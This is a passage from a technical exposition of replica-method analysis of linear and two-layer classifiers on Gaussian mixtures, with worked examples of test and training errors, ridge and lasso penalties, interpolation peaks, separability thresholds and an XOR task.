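Loureiro and colleagues instead obtain the training loss by differentiating with respect to $\beta$. Cui does the same, with the ridge penalty included. Cui also shows that at a fixed point of GAMP, the proximal point computed for each training example equals the trained network's local field on that example.

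Because $\varphi$ is arbitrary, the argument gives the whole distribution of the training fields, which can be very different from a Gaussian. With the hinge loss and a linear classifier, every training point with $1-V\le y\omega\le1$ has $yh=1$, so a finite fraction of the points lies on the margin.

One can also compute the training loss from the envelope by subtracting the cost of moving the fields:

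$$\alpha\,\epsilon_\ell=\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E_\xi\mathcal M_k(\omega_k)-\frac12\sum_k\mathrm{Tr}(\hat q_kV_k).$$

Adding the ridge penalty, $\frac\lambda2$ times $\mathbb E_\nu\mathrm{Tr}[A(SS^\top+\sum_j\gamma_j\hat q_j)A]$, must reproduce $f$. This is a useful test of a numerical solution, because an error in any equation usually makes the sum differ from $f$.

For a linear classifier on two opposite clusters with a common covariance, the training error has a closed form. Write the loss as a convex, decreasing function $\ell(yh)$ near zero. The proximal point for $y=1$ increases with $\omega$ and crosses zero at $\omega=V\ell'(0)$, so

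$$\epsilon_t=Q\!\left(\frac{m+V|\ell'(0)|}{\sqrt q}\right),\qquad \epsilon_g=Q\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt q}\right).$$

The slope $|\ell'(0)|$ is 1 for the linear, square and hinge losses and $1/2$ for the logistic loss. These formulas are not enough to rank the losses, because $m$, $q$ and $V$ also depend on the loss.

In the linear-loss example with $\|\mu\|=1$, the training error is 8 per cent at $\alpha=1$, against a test error of 24 per cent. At $\alpha=4$ the two are 13 and 19 per cent. Here one can see the source of the gap directly. The trained weights are

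$$\hat w=\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt d}\sum_\nu y^\nu x^\nu,$$

and the term from a point's own $x^\nu$ adds $\|x^\nu\|^2/(\lambda d)\approx1/\lambda$ to $y^\nu$ times its local field. That is exactly the shift $V$ in the formula, and a test point does not receive it.

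## Computing test and training errors: two clusters by hand

For a single linear unit trained with the square loss, the saddle-point equations reduce to one quadratic equation and two linear ones, so computing the errors takes only a pocket calculator. The solution also shows why the test error can peak when $n=d$ and why a very strong ridge penalty can be the best choice.

### Reducing the equations

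This example has two equally likely clusters with means $\pm\mu$, where $\|\mu\|=1$, and covariance $\Delta I$. The labels are $y=\pm1$, the output is $h=w^\top x/\sqrt d$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(y-h)^2$ with ridge strength $\lambda$. By symmetry, the two clusters have the same $V$ and $q$ and opposite mean fields $\pm m$.

The proximal point is $(\omega+yV)/(1+V)$, so the force is $f=(y-\omega)/(1+V)$. In the cluster with label $+1$, $\omega$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $q$. The force then has mean $(1-m)/(1+V)$ and mean square $((1-m)^2+q)/(1+V)^2$, and its slope in $\omega$ is $-1/(1+V)$. In the other cluster both the force and the mean change sign, so the contributions of the two clusters add up. With $\hat V$, $\hat m$ and $\hat q$ now standing for these totals,

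$$\hat V=\frac{\alpha}{1+V},\qquad \hat m=\frac{\alpha(1-m)}{1+V},\qquad \hat q=\frac{\alpha\left[(1-m)^2+q\right]}{(1+V)^2}.$$

All eigenvalues of the covariance equal $\Delta$, so the other half of the equations becomes

$$V=\frac{\Delta}{\lambda+\Delta\hat V},\qquad m=\frac{\hat m}{\lambda+\Delta\hat V},\qquad q=\frac{\Delta(\hat m^2+\Delta\hat q)}{(\lambda+\Delta\hat V)^2}.$$

The equation for $V$ involves neither $m$ nor $q$. Eliminating $\hat V$ gives a quadratic with one positive root, and $m$ follows directly:

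$$\lambda V^2+\left[\lambda+\Delta(\alpha-1)\right]V-\Delta=0,\qquad m=\frac{\alpha V}{\Delta(1+V)+\alpha V}.$$

The remaining equation is linear in $q$. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues give the same closed forms in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, but they define $q$ as $\|\hat w\|^2/d$, which equals $q/\Delta$ in our notation.

### The numbers at two points per dimension

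For $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=\lambda=1$ the quadratic is $V^2+2V-1=0$, so $V=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$ and $\hat V=\sqrt2$. The other values follow in turn:

$$m=\frac{0.828}{1.414+0.828}=0.369,\qquad \hat m=1.414\times0.631=0.892,\qquad q=0.1716\,(0.795+0.398+q)=0.247.$$

The test error is $Q(m/\sqrt q)=Q(0.743)=0.229$. For the training error, we add the shift $V$ that a training point receives to $m$, which gives $Q((m+V)/\sqrt q)=Q(1.576)=0.057$.

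The mean training loss is

$$\epsilon_\ell=\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-m)^2+q}{(1+V)^2}=0.161 .$$

Without the denominator, the same expression gives the mean loss on new points, which is 0.322. Training on a point divides its expected loss by $(1+V)^2$, which is exactly 2 here.

An independent check comes from the gradient of the risk, which vanishes at $\hat w$. For the square loss, the minimal risk is therefore $\frac12\sum_\nu(1-y^\nu h^\nu)$. The average of $y^\nu h^\nu$ over the training points is $(m+V)/(1+V)=0.554$, so the minimal risk per dimension is $0.446$. The two parts of the risk, $\alpha\epsilon_\ell=0.322$ and the penalty $\lambda q/(2\Delta)=0.124$, add up to the same number.

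### Why a strong ridge penalty helps

Changing only $\lambda$ in this example gives the following values.

| $\lambda$ | $V$ | $m$ | $q$ | Test error | Training error | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\to0$ | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.282 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.478 | 0.590 | 0.267 | 0.043 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.369 | 0.247 | 0.229 | 0.057 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.135 | 0.028 | 0.209 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
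| $\to\infty$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.110 | 0.500 |

The test error falls with each row of the table, while the training error rises. Someone who knew the means would misclassify a test point with probability $Q(1)=0.159$. In this example, learning from a finite sample adds at least 5 percentage points to that error, and how much more it adds depends on the ridge penalty.

To see why, divide the equation for $q$ by the square of the equation for $m$. With $f$ now multiplied by the label, so that both clusters have the same distribution of forces,

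$$\frac{q}{m^2}=\Delta\left[1+\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\,\chi\right],\qquad \chi=\frac{\mathbb E[f^2]}{(\mathbb E f)^2}\ge1 .$$

The trained weights are a sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label and its force, and $\chi$ measures how unequal these forces are. In this mixture every training point carries the same amount of information about $\mu$, so equal forces are best. The square loss gives badly fitted points more weight, with $\chi=1.62$ at $\lambda=1$ and $\chi=4$ as $\lambda\to0$.

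Nothing in this formula for $q/m^2$ is specific to the square loss. It holds for any convex loss that depends on $yh$, and since $\chi$ cannot be less than 1, no choice of loss and ridge strength can do better than

$$\epsilon_g=Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\Delta(\Delta+\alpha)}}\right).$$

A large ridge penalty reaches this value because it shrinks the weights until every output is close to zero. The loss is then nearly linear, $\ell(yh)\approx\ell(0)+\ell'(0)\,yh$, so every point contributes to the gradient with the same coefficient, $\ell'(0)$. The classifier becomes the rule that averages the labelled points, which is the solution we found earlier for the linear loss.

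The bound also equals the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any method can achieve when it knows $\Delta$, the cluster sizes and the Gaussian distribution of the entries of $\mu$, but not $\mu$ itself. Mignacco and colleagues derived this error and compared it with the test errors of the square, hinge and logistic losses for $\lambda$ between $10^{-8}$ and 10. With equal clusters, all three approached the Bayes-optimal error as $\lambda$ grew, so the choice of loss, which matters a good deal without a penalty, stops mattering when the penalty is strong. Their analytical argument for this result covers any loss with a finite second derivative at the origin.

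The result depends on the noise being the same in every direction and in both clusters. When Loureiro and colleagues applied ridge regression to two equally likely, opposite clusters with covariances $I/10$ and $I/100$, the best $\lambda$ was finite and varied with $\alpha$. This makes sense, because a point from the noisier cluster carries less information about the means and should count for less. They also found a finite optimum with covariances taken from two image datasets.

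The optimal $\lambda$ can even be negative. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) constructs such a case, with two Gaussian classes, no mislabelled points and infinitely many dimensions. A few directions have a large variance, and the variances of the rest decay slowly. A plausible reason is that the many weak directions already regularize the solution, as a ridge penalty would, and a negative $\lambda$ removes some of the excess regularization.

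### The interpolation peak

Without a penalty, more data can make the classifier worse. For $\alpha>1$, the quadratic gives $V=1/(\alpha-1)$ as $\lambda\to0$, which diverges as $\alpha$ falls to 1. For $\alpha<1$, $V$ is approximately $\Delta(1-\alpha)/\lambda$, which diverges as $\lambda\to0$. With fewer points than weights, the classifier can match every label exactly, so a training point can freely change its own output.

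Substituting these values into the equations for $m$ and $q$ gives the test error in closed form:

$$\epsilon_g=Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\Delta(\alpha+\Delta)}}\right)\ \ (\alpha<1),\qquad \epsilon_g=Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha-1}{\Delta(\alpha+\Delta)}}\right)\ \ (\alpha>1).$$

Both expressions equal $1/2$, which is chance level, at $\alpha=1$. For $\Delta=1$ the error first falls to 0.339 at $\alpha=0.41$, then climbs to 0.5, and returns to 0.339 only at $\alpha=1.41$. A learner with $0.41d$ points would thus need another $d$ points to get back to the same error.

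The mean field $m$ rises from 0.33 at $\alpha=0.5$ to 0.5 at $\alpha=1$, its value with unlimited data, and stays there. The variance $q$ rises from 0.67 at $\alpha=0.5$ to 4.7 at $\alpha=0.9$, diverges at $\alpha=1$, then falls to 5.3 at $\alpha=1.1$ and 0.75 at $\alpha=2$. It is large near $\alpha=1$ because, when $n$ is close to $d$, the system of equations that sets each output equal to its label is barely solvable, and solving it requires very large weights in directions unrelated to $\mu$.

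Even a small penalty removes most of the peak. At $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=1$, the error is 0.382 for $\lambda=0.01$, 0.314 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.257 for $\lambda=1$. The best possible error is 0.240. Mignacco and colleagues connect the peak to "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and falls again, and note that Opper and Kinzel described similar behaviour in 1996.

Stopping training early is another way to keep the weights small. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies gradient descent on the logistic loss for two clusters whose labels are sometimes flipped. In one experiment, with 972 points in 3888 dimensions and 10 per cent of labels flipped, the test error first fell and then rose as the classifier approached a perfect fit. The paper's rule is to stop training when the length of the weight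 vector first reaches four times that of the ideal one. This achieves the best possible rate of improvement with $n$ when the variances decay quickly across directions. Classifiers that fit every training label can need exponentially more samples to reach the same accuracy. Because the rule requires knowing the length of the ideal vector, it shows what early stopping can achieve but is not a practical method.

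### The separability threshold

The hinge and logistic losses are small when the outputs have the right sign and are large enough, even if they differ from the labels. The peak for these losses is therefore at a different place, the separability threshold $\alpha^*$, above which no linear classifier gets every training point right.

The equations of the worked example suggest where the threshold lies. For any convex loss on this mixture, combining the equations for $m$, $q$ and $V$ gives

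$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[(p-\omega)^2\right]=q-\Delta m^2,$$

where $p-\omega$ is the amount by which training moves a point's field. (In the example with $\lambda=1$, both sides equal 0.111.) The right-hand side is the part of the variance that comes from weights orthogonal to $\mu$. It acts as a budget, because only these weights can fit the accidents of the sample.

Suppose that $\|\hat w\|^2/d=1$ and that $\hat w$ makes an angle with cosine $c$ to $\mu$. Then $q=\Delta$ and $m=c$, so the budget is $\Delta(1-c^2)$. To classify every training point correctly, training has to move each field with $y\omega<0$ at least to zero. Comparing the cost of these moves with the budget, and choosing the best $c$, gives

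$$\alpha^*=\max_{0\le c\le1}\ \frac{1-c^2}{\displaystyle\int_0^\infty u^2\,\phi\!\left(u+\frac{c}{\sqrt\Delta}\right)du},$$

with $\phi$ the standard Gaussian density. The argument is rough, but it leads to the formula that Mignacco and colleagues proved, specialised to equal clusters.

For $\Delta=1$ the maximum is $\alpha^*\approx3.70$, at $c\approx0.61$. It rises to about 6.7 for $\Delta=0.5$ and falls to 2.7 for $\Delta=2$. As $\Delta\to\infty$ the clusters become indistinguishable, the labels are effectively random, and the threshold tends to 2, as Thomas Cover found in 1965 and Gardner's calculation also shows. Unequal clusters are easier to separate because a bias alone gets most labels right. When the smaller cluster contains one point in five, the threshold is about 2.7 even for very noisy data.

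The threshold matters in statistics because minimizing the logistic loss without a penalty is maximum likelihood estimation. On separable data, scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss, so no finite estimate exists. Cover's result assumes that the labels are independent of the inputs. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, asked whether a similar transition occurs when the labels depend on the inputs. It does for the mixture.

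Below the threshold, the direction of the weights still has a limit as $\lambda\to0$. For both the hinge and logistic losses, this limit is the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training point as far as possible from the boundary. Mignacco and colleagues found that the logistic loss converges very slowly. At $\alpha=2$ it had not converged by $\log\lambda\approx-10$, whereas at $\alpha=10$, above the threshold, both losses had practically reached their separate limits by $\log\lambda\approx-3$. A simulation with a seemingly negligible penalty may therefore be far from the max-margin solution.

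The threshold can also depend on how the loss treats well-classified points. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, added a convex penalty on the output to the logistic loss, as label smoothing does in practice. They considered clusters with noise in every direction except that of $\mu$. The penalty lowers the critical value of $n/d$ from 2 to 1. The penalized loss has a minimum at a finite output, so training pushes $yh$ toward the same value for all points. Once $n>d$, only weights parallel to $\mu$ can make $yh$ exactly equal for all points, and those weights classify new points perfectly. Without the penalty, the logistic loss can approach zero along any direction that separates the training points, and up to $n=2d$ such a direction exists in the noise.

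### Clusters of unequal size

An infinitely strong ridge loses its advantage whenever the clusters differ in size, at least if the classifier has an unpenalised bias $b$. For the square loss, Mignacco and colleagues obtain $b=(2\rho-1)(1-m)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of points with label $+1$. As $\lambda$ grows, $m$ and $q$ shrink to zero while $b$ approaches $2\rho-1$, so the classifier ends up assigning every point to the larger cluster.

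For $\rho=0.2$, $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=1$, their closed forms give a test error of 0.219 without a penalty, which is worse than always guessing the larger cluster. The error falls to a minimum of 0.162 near $\lambda=1.1$, then rises to 0.200 as $\lambda\to\infty$. The Bayes-optimal error is 0.141. They found the same pattern for the logistic loss, where the best $\lambda$ is finite and the error stays above the Bayes-optimal value.

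The bias causes part of the gap. Keeping the direction of $\hat w$ from the limit $\lambda\to\infty$ but choosing the best bias lowers the error to 0.152. The rest of the gap comes from how the points are weighted. The fitted bias leaves larger residuals in the smaller cluster, so each of its points counts four times as much as a point from the larger cluster. Equal weights would again be better, because the clusters have opposite means and every point is equally informative about $\mu$. Averaging the labelled points and adding the right bias reaches the Bayes-optimal error.

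The same effect limits what simulations can show for equal clusters. In a sample of 2000 points with $d=1000$, chance typically makes one class larger by about 45 points, which gives a bias of about 0.02. The mean field is roughly $\alpha/\lambda=2/\lambda$ for large $\lambda$, so the bias becomes larger than the mean field when $\lambda$ is around 100. This is why the simulated error of Mignacco and colleagues always rose again at very large $\lambda$, even at $\rho=0.5$, and why one has to tune $\lambda$ at any finite size. A classifier without a bias, as in the worked example, avoids the problem.

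Limited data also raises the error rate more for the smaller cluster. In the example with $\rho=0.2$, a classifier that knows $\mu$ misclassifies 38 per cent of the smaller cluster and 4.5 per cent of the larger one. The Bayes-optimal classifier at $\alpha=2$ misclassifies 51 and 4.8 per cent, respectively.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, traced this asymmetry to the training fields of the max-margin classifier. Within each cluster, these follow the same Gaussian as the fields of new points, except that every value below the margin moves up to exactly the margin. In their simulation, with 10,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, $\|\mu\|=1.75$ and 15 per cent of points in the smaller cluster, more than half of the smaller cluster's fields moved in this way. The two clusters share one "overfitting budget", and the smaller one uses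 a disproportionate part of it. Their remedy is to include the class sizes in the loss, so that the two classes have different margins.

### More than two classes

A linear classifier for $K$ classes has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output. For the square loss with equal covariances $\Delta I$, Loureiro and colleagues show that the matrix $V$ is the identity times the number from the quadratic above. The interpolation peak therefore stays at $\alpha=1$ for any number of classes.

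They then used the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. Its proximal operator has no closed form, so they computed it numerically. The clusters were equally likely and had independent Gaussian means of length about 1, with $\Delta=1/2$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$. For $K$ from 2 to 5, the test error had a cusp at a threshold $\alpha_K^*$. The training error was zero below this threshold and positive above it. The predictions agreed closely with averages over 100 simulations at $d=1000$.

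For two classes, the earlier formula gives the threshold. Two independent means of length 1 lie $\sqrt2$ apart, so each is $1/\sqrt2$ from the midpoint, and the noise also has standard deviation $1/\sqrt2$. The ratio of this distance to the standard deviation is the same as in the worked example with $\Delta=1$, so $\alpha_2^*\approx3.70$.

The threshold increases with $K$ and decreases with $\Delta$. Loureiro and colleagues explain the first trend by the size of the clusters: at fixed $\alpha$ each one has only $\alpha d/K$ points, which makes it easier to separate from the others. The error on new points can still be higher with more clusters. At $\alpha=2$ their formula for the Bayes-optimal error gives 0.207 for two classes, the same as in the worked example, and 0.347 for three. For three balanced clusters, the test error with cross-entropy loss approached the Bayes-optimal error as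 $\lambda$ grew, as it does for two.

### Sparse means and the absolute-value penalty

If only a few coordinates distinguish the clusters, the $\ell_1$ (lasso) penalty $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$ may work better than the ridge penalty because it sets many weights to zero. Loureiro and colleagues compared the two using the square loss and the best $\lambda$ for each.

The two clusters have opposite means that are non-zero in only 10 per cent of the coordinates. These relevant coordinates have variance $\Delta_1=0.1$, and the irrelevant ones have variance $\Delta_2$, which is varied. In the relevant coordinates the entries of $\sqrt d\,\mu$ are standard Gaussian, so $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu=0.1/0.1=1$. Someone who knows the means therefore errs with probability 0.159 whatever the value of $\Delta_2$, so the irrelevant coordinates only make learning harder.

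One can calculate by hand the most that the lasso could gain. A learner given the relevant coordinates works in only $0.1d$ dimensions, so it has ten times as many points per dimension. At $\alpha=1$ its best error is $Q(\sqrt{10/11})=0.170$, and no method that has to find these coordinates can do better. The ridge equations for the same mixture give the following.

| $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1/\Delta_2$ | Best ridge error, $\alpha=1$ | Best error if the relevant coordinates are known |
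|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.170 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.170 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.171 | 0.170 |

The ridge classifier does badly when the irrelevant coordinates are noisier than the relevant ones, which leaves much room for improvement, but it is already almost perfect when the irrelevant coordinates have little noise. The comparison by Loureiro and colleagues is consistent with this. Once $\alpha$ was large enough, the lasso did considerably better than ridge for $\Delta_1/\Delta_2$ up to about 1, and the two penalties performed similarly above that. The lasso had the higher training loss where it had the lower test error.

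When $\Delta_1/\Delta_2$ was 0.1 or less and $\alpha$ was small, the $\ell_1$ penalty worked best in the limit $\lambda\to0$. This limit, called basis pursuit, selects the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the labels exactly.

The saddle-point equations also predict how many weights the lasso keeps. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the equation for $V$ becomes

$$V\hat V=\text{fraction of non-zero weights}.$$

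For the square loss, $\hat V=\alpha/(1+V)$ as before, so this fraction is $\alpha V/(1+V)$. This is always below $\alpha$, so the lasso never keeps more weights than there are training points. At small $\Delta_1/\Delta_2$, and with $\lambda$ tuned at each $\alpha$, Loureiro and colleagues found that the fraction was not monotonic in $\alpha$.

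## Solving the equations for a trained hidden layer: four clusters in an XOR layout

A hidden layer is needed only when no linear rule separates the classes. The simplest such mixture has four clusters arranged like the truth table of exclusive or (XOR). The saddle-point equations for this mixture always have a solution in which the network learns nothing, so we must also determine when a better solution exists.

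### The task and the best possible error

Two clusters, at $+\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$, have label $+1$, and two more, at $+\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, have label $-1$. All four are equally likely and have covariance $\Delta I$. The vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are orthogonal and have the same length $s$. (In this example $s$ is a length, not the number of replicas.)

A linear classifier without a bias misclassifies exactly half of all new points, whatever its weights. The clusters at $+\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ have the same label, but if the local field is positive with probability $P$ in the first, it is positive with probability $1-P$ in the second. A bias could in principle lower the error. For $s=2$ and $\Delta=1$, the best line separates one cluster from the other three and misclassifies 36 per cent of points.

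Training with a convex loss does not find that line. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ leaves the mixture and its labels unchanged, so $w$ and $-w$ have the same expected loss. By convexity, the expected loss at $w=0$ is no higher. The trained weights are then uncorrelated with the means, and the test error is one half.

Someone who knows the means can assign each point the label of the nearest one. Only the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ along $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ matter, and the rule gives label $+1$ if $|x_1|>|x_2|$, which is the same as requiring $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ to have the same sign. For a point from the cluster at $+\mu_1$, the sum and the difference are independent Gaussians with mean $s$ and variance $2\Delta$. Each is negative with probability $p$, and the rule errs when exactly one of them is:

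$$\epsilon_{\text{best}}=2p(1-p),\qquad p=Q\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\Delta}}\right).$$

For $s=2$ and $\Delta=1$, this gives $p=0.079$ and an error of 0.145.

A small network can compute this rule exactly. Four ReLU units with weights along $+\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $+\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, and output weights $1,1,-1,-1$, produce a multiple of $|x_1|-|x_2|$. With the activation $h^2$, two units are enough, because $x_1^2-x_2^2$ has the same sign.

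### The equations for $r$ hidden units

All clusters have the same covariance, so they share one matrix $V$ and one matrix $q$. Their mean fields come in opposite pairs, $\pm m_1$ and $\pm m_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are vectors with one entry per hidden unit. Let $f_y(\omega)=V^{-1}(h-\omega)$ be the force on a training point with label $y$, with $h$ the proximal point, and let $\hat V$ and $\hat q$ be the sums of the conjugates over the four clusters. The general equations then become

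$$A=(\lambda I+\Delta\hat V)^{-1},\qquad V=\Delta A,\qquad m_1=s^2A\hat m_1,\qquad m_2=s^2A\hat m_2,$$

$$q=\frac{\Delta}{s^2}\left(m_1m_1^\top+m_2m_2^\top\right)+\Delta^2A\hat qA,$$

$$\hat m_1=\frac\alpha4\,\mathbb E_\xi\!\left[f_+(m_1+q^{1/2}\xi)-f_+(-m_1+q^{1/2}\xi)\right],$$

and $\hat m_2$ has the same form with $f_-$ and $m_2$. The first part of $q$ comes from weights in the plane of the two means. The second part is noise that the finite sample leaves in the other $d-2$ directions. In all there are $r(r+3)$ unknowns and as many conjugates, so four units require 28 of each.

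The loss in these equations is not convex in $h$, even if it is convex in the network's output. For example, with the square loss and one unit with activation $h^2$, the loss for a point with label $+1$ falls as $h$ moves away from 0 in either direction. The loss therefore curves downwards at $h=0$, which cannot happen for a linear unit with a convex loss.

### The uninformative solution and its stability

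If $m_1=0$, the two terms in $\hat m_1$ cancel because the clusters at $+\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ pull the hidden units in opposite directions with equal strength, which makes $m_1=0$ again. The same holds for $m_2$, so $m_1=m_2=0$ solves the equations for every activation, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. At this solution all four clusters have the same distribution of test fields, and the test error is one half. The training error can be much lower because the network can still memorise some of the labels.

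To see whether a small alignment with $\mu_1$ grows, we expand the forces to first order in $m_1$. Define

$$C_y=-\mathbb E_\xi\!\left[\nabla_\omega f_y(q^{1/2}\xi)\right],$$

the average curvature of the loss for label $y$ at the uninformative solution, after allowing for the movement of the field. The expansion gives $\hat m_1=-\frac\alpha2C_+m_1$. The matrices $V$ and $q$ change only at second order, since they are the same for $m_1$ and $-m_1$. One round of the equations therefore replaces $m_1$ with

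$$-\frac{\alpha s^2}{2}\,A\,C_+\,m_1 .$$

The alignment grows without changing sign if this matrix has an eigenvalue above 1. Since $A^{-1}=\lambda I+\frac{\alpha\Delta}{2}(C_++C_-)$, this is equivalent to a negative eigenvalue of

$$\boxed{\;\mathcal K_1=\lambda I+\frac\alpha2\left[(\Delta+s^2)\,C_++\Delta\,C_-\right]\;}$$

The matrix $\mathcal K_1$ gives the curvature of the risk along $\mu_1$. The mean square coordinate in that direction is $\Delta+s^2$ for points with label $+1$ and $\Delta$ for points with label $-1$. Each label contributes its own curvature multiplied by its mean square coordinate. Exchanging $C_+$ and $C_-$ gives the matrix $\mathcal K_2$ for $\mu_2$. The critical $\alpha$ is the value at which the lowest eigenvalue of either matrix first reaches zero.

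For most activations this is an implicit condition, because $C_+$ and $C_-$ depend on $\alpha$ through $V$ and $q$. One solves the equations with $m_1=m_2=0$ over a range of $\alpha$ and tracks the lowest eigenvalue. With a convex loss and a linear unit, both curvatures are non-negative, so the uninformative solution never becomes unstable.

A better solution can exist before this point, because the expansion only detects solutions close to $m=0$. Suppose that $f(u)$ is the minimal risk per dimension among weights whose squared alignment with the means is $u$, and that

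$$f(u)=f_0+c_1u+c_2u^2+c_3u^3,\qquad c_2<0<c_3 .$$

The uninformative solution $m=0$ is stable as long as $c_1>0$. A second minimum, at a finite alignment, exists when $c_1<c_2^2/(3c_3)$ and has lower risk than $m=0$ when $c_1<c_2^2/(4c_3)$. As the amount of data grows and $c_1$ falls, the global minimiser jumps to a finite alignment while $m=0$ is still locally stable. An algorithm that starts with little alignment and moves downhill would then miss the better solution, so the stability condition alone does not determine the test error of the global minimiser.

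### A network that can be solved by hand

For one choice of activation and loss, every step has a closed form. Take two hidden units with $\sigma(h)=h^2/2$, output weights $+1$ and $-1$, and the linear loss

$$\ell=-\frac y2\left(h_1^2-h_2^2\right).$$

The risk is now quadratic in the weights, so a ridge penalty would make the minimiser either zero or infinite. We instead fix the length of each $w_j$ to $\sqrt d$, and $\lambda$ becomes an unknown that enforces this length.

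The two units no longer interact. The first maximises $w_1^\top Mw_1$ and the second minimises $w_2^\top Mw_2$, with

$$M=\frac1d\sum_{\nu=1}^{n}y^\nu x^\nu x^{\nu\top}.$$

The trained weights are the top and bottom eigenvectors of $M$, so readers can check the results below with a few lines of linear algebra.

The proximal points are $h_1=\omega_1/(1-yV)$ and $h_2=\omega_2/(1+yV)$, where $V$ is now a number and is the same for both units by symmetry. For the first unit this gives $C_+=-1/(1-V)$ and $C_-=1/(1+V)$. The curvature for label $+1$ is negative, as an instability requires. If $m\neq0$, the equation for the mean field fixes $V$, and the condition on the length then gives the cosine $c$ of the angle between $w_1$ and $\mu_1$:

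$$V=\frac{2\Delta}{2\Delta+\alpha s^2},\qquad c^2=(1-V)\left[1-\frac{\alpha V^2(1+V^2)}{(1-V^2)^2}\right].$$

The second unit has the same cosine with $\mu_2$. On a new point from the cluster at $+\mu_1$, the two fields are independent Gaussians with means $cs$ and 0 and variance $\Delta$. The test error is therefore the best possible error with $s$ shortened to $cs$:

$$\epsilon_g=2p(1-p),\qquad p=Q\!\left(\frac{cs}{\sqrt{2\Delta}}\right).$$

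For a training point with label $+1$, the proximal points enlarge the first field and shrink the second. The network misclassifies the point only if $|\omega_2|$ is more than $(1+V)/(1-V)$ times $|\omega_1|$. The results for $s=2$ and $\Delta=1$ are as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Cosine $c$ | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.064 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.317 | 0.104 |
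| 1 | 0.75 | 0.247 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.202 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.175 | 0.129 |
| $\to\infty$ | 1 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

At $\alpha=0.1$, the network classifies 94 per cent of its training points correctly but performs at chance on new ones. The cosine becomes positive at $\alpha\approx0.127$, where the bracket in the formula for $c^2$ vanishes. $\mathcal K_1$ loses its stability at exactly this point, so in this network no better solution exists below this threshold. Halving the separation $s$ raises the threshold to about 2.26, and for weak signals it approaches $4\Delta^2/s^4$.

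Both solutions exist above the threshold, and the free energy tells them apart. It equals minus half the sum of the two units' values of

$$\lambda=\frac\Delta V+\frac{\alpha\Delta V}{1-V^2}.$$

At $\alpha=1$, the informative solution has $V=1/3$ and a free energy of $-3.375$, while the uninformative one has $V=1/\sqrt3$ and a free energy of $-2.598$. Solutions in which only one unit aligns with its mean have a free energy of $-2.987$. A numerical solver could return any of these, but only the one with the lowest free energy describes the trained network. The others correspond to saddle points of the risk. Cui notes more generally that other solutions of the saddle-point equations may describe critical points that are not global minima.

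The transition happens when one eigenvalue of $M$ separates from the continuous bulk of the others and its eigenvector begins to point towards $\mu_1$. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, locate such outliers for a broad class of matrices in which each data point has a weight that depends on its label and local fields. The class includes the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for a two-layer network on the XOR mixture. They do not determine the exact signal-to-noise thresholds for that network.

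### Solving the equations numerically

No one seems to have published a replica solution of this task for a more standard network, such as ReLU units trained with the square loss. The general equations in Cui's review cover this case, but the review's examples do not include XOR, so one has to solve the equations numerically. Cui suggests iterating them until the values stop changing. Several parts of this procedure are harder for a trained hidden layer than for a linear classifier.

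Each round requires averages over $r$ Gaussian variables for each cluster. With four units, a grid of 20 points per variable has 160,000 nodes. The usual alternative is random sampling, which with 100,000 draws has an error of about 0.3 per cent of the standard deviation of the averaged quantity. Reusing the same draws in every round helps, because fresh draws keep changing the values and make it hard to tell whether they have converged.

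The inner minimisation, which finds the proximal point, may stop at a local minimum if the search starts at $h=\omega$. For ReLU units and the square loss, one can find the proximal point reliably by treating each choice of which fields are positive as a separate problem. Within each choice, the network's output is linear in $h$, so the problem is convex and quadratic with sign constraints. Four units give 16 such problems, and the best of their solutions is the proximal point. Smooth activations do not divide the problem into a finite number of cases like this, so one runs the search from several starting values of $h$. For $\hat V$, one uses the formula that averages $f\xi^\top$, because it accounts for jumps in the proximal point.

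Iterating the equations without damping can diverge even when the solution is correct. Consider a linear unit with the square loss on the XOR mixture, at $\alpha>1$ and with almost no ridge penalty. Its two curvatures are equal, and each iteration multiplies a small $m_1$ by $-s^2/(2\Delta)$. For $s=2$ and $\Delta=1$ this factor is $-2$, so $m_1$ changes sign and doubles in size at each step, although the correct value is $m_1=0$. Damping the iteration by averaging the old and new values changes the factor to $-1/2$, and the iteration converges. Damping cannot remove a true instability, where the factor is above 1, because the average of 1 and that factor is also above 1.

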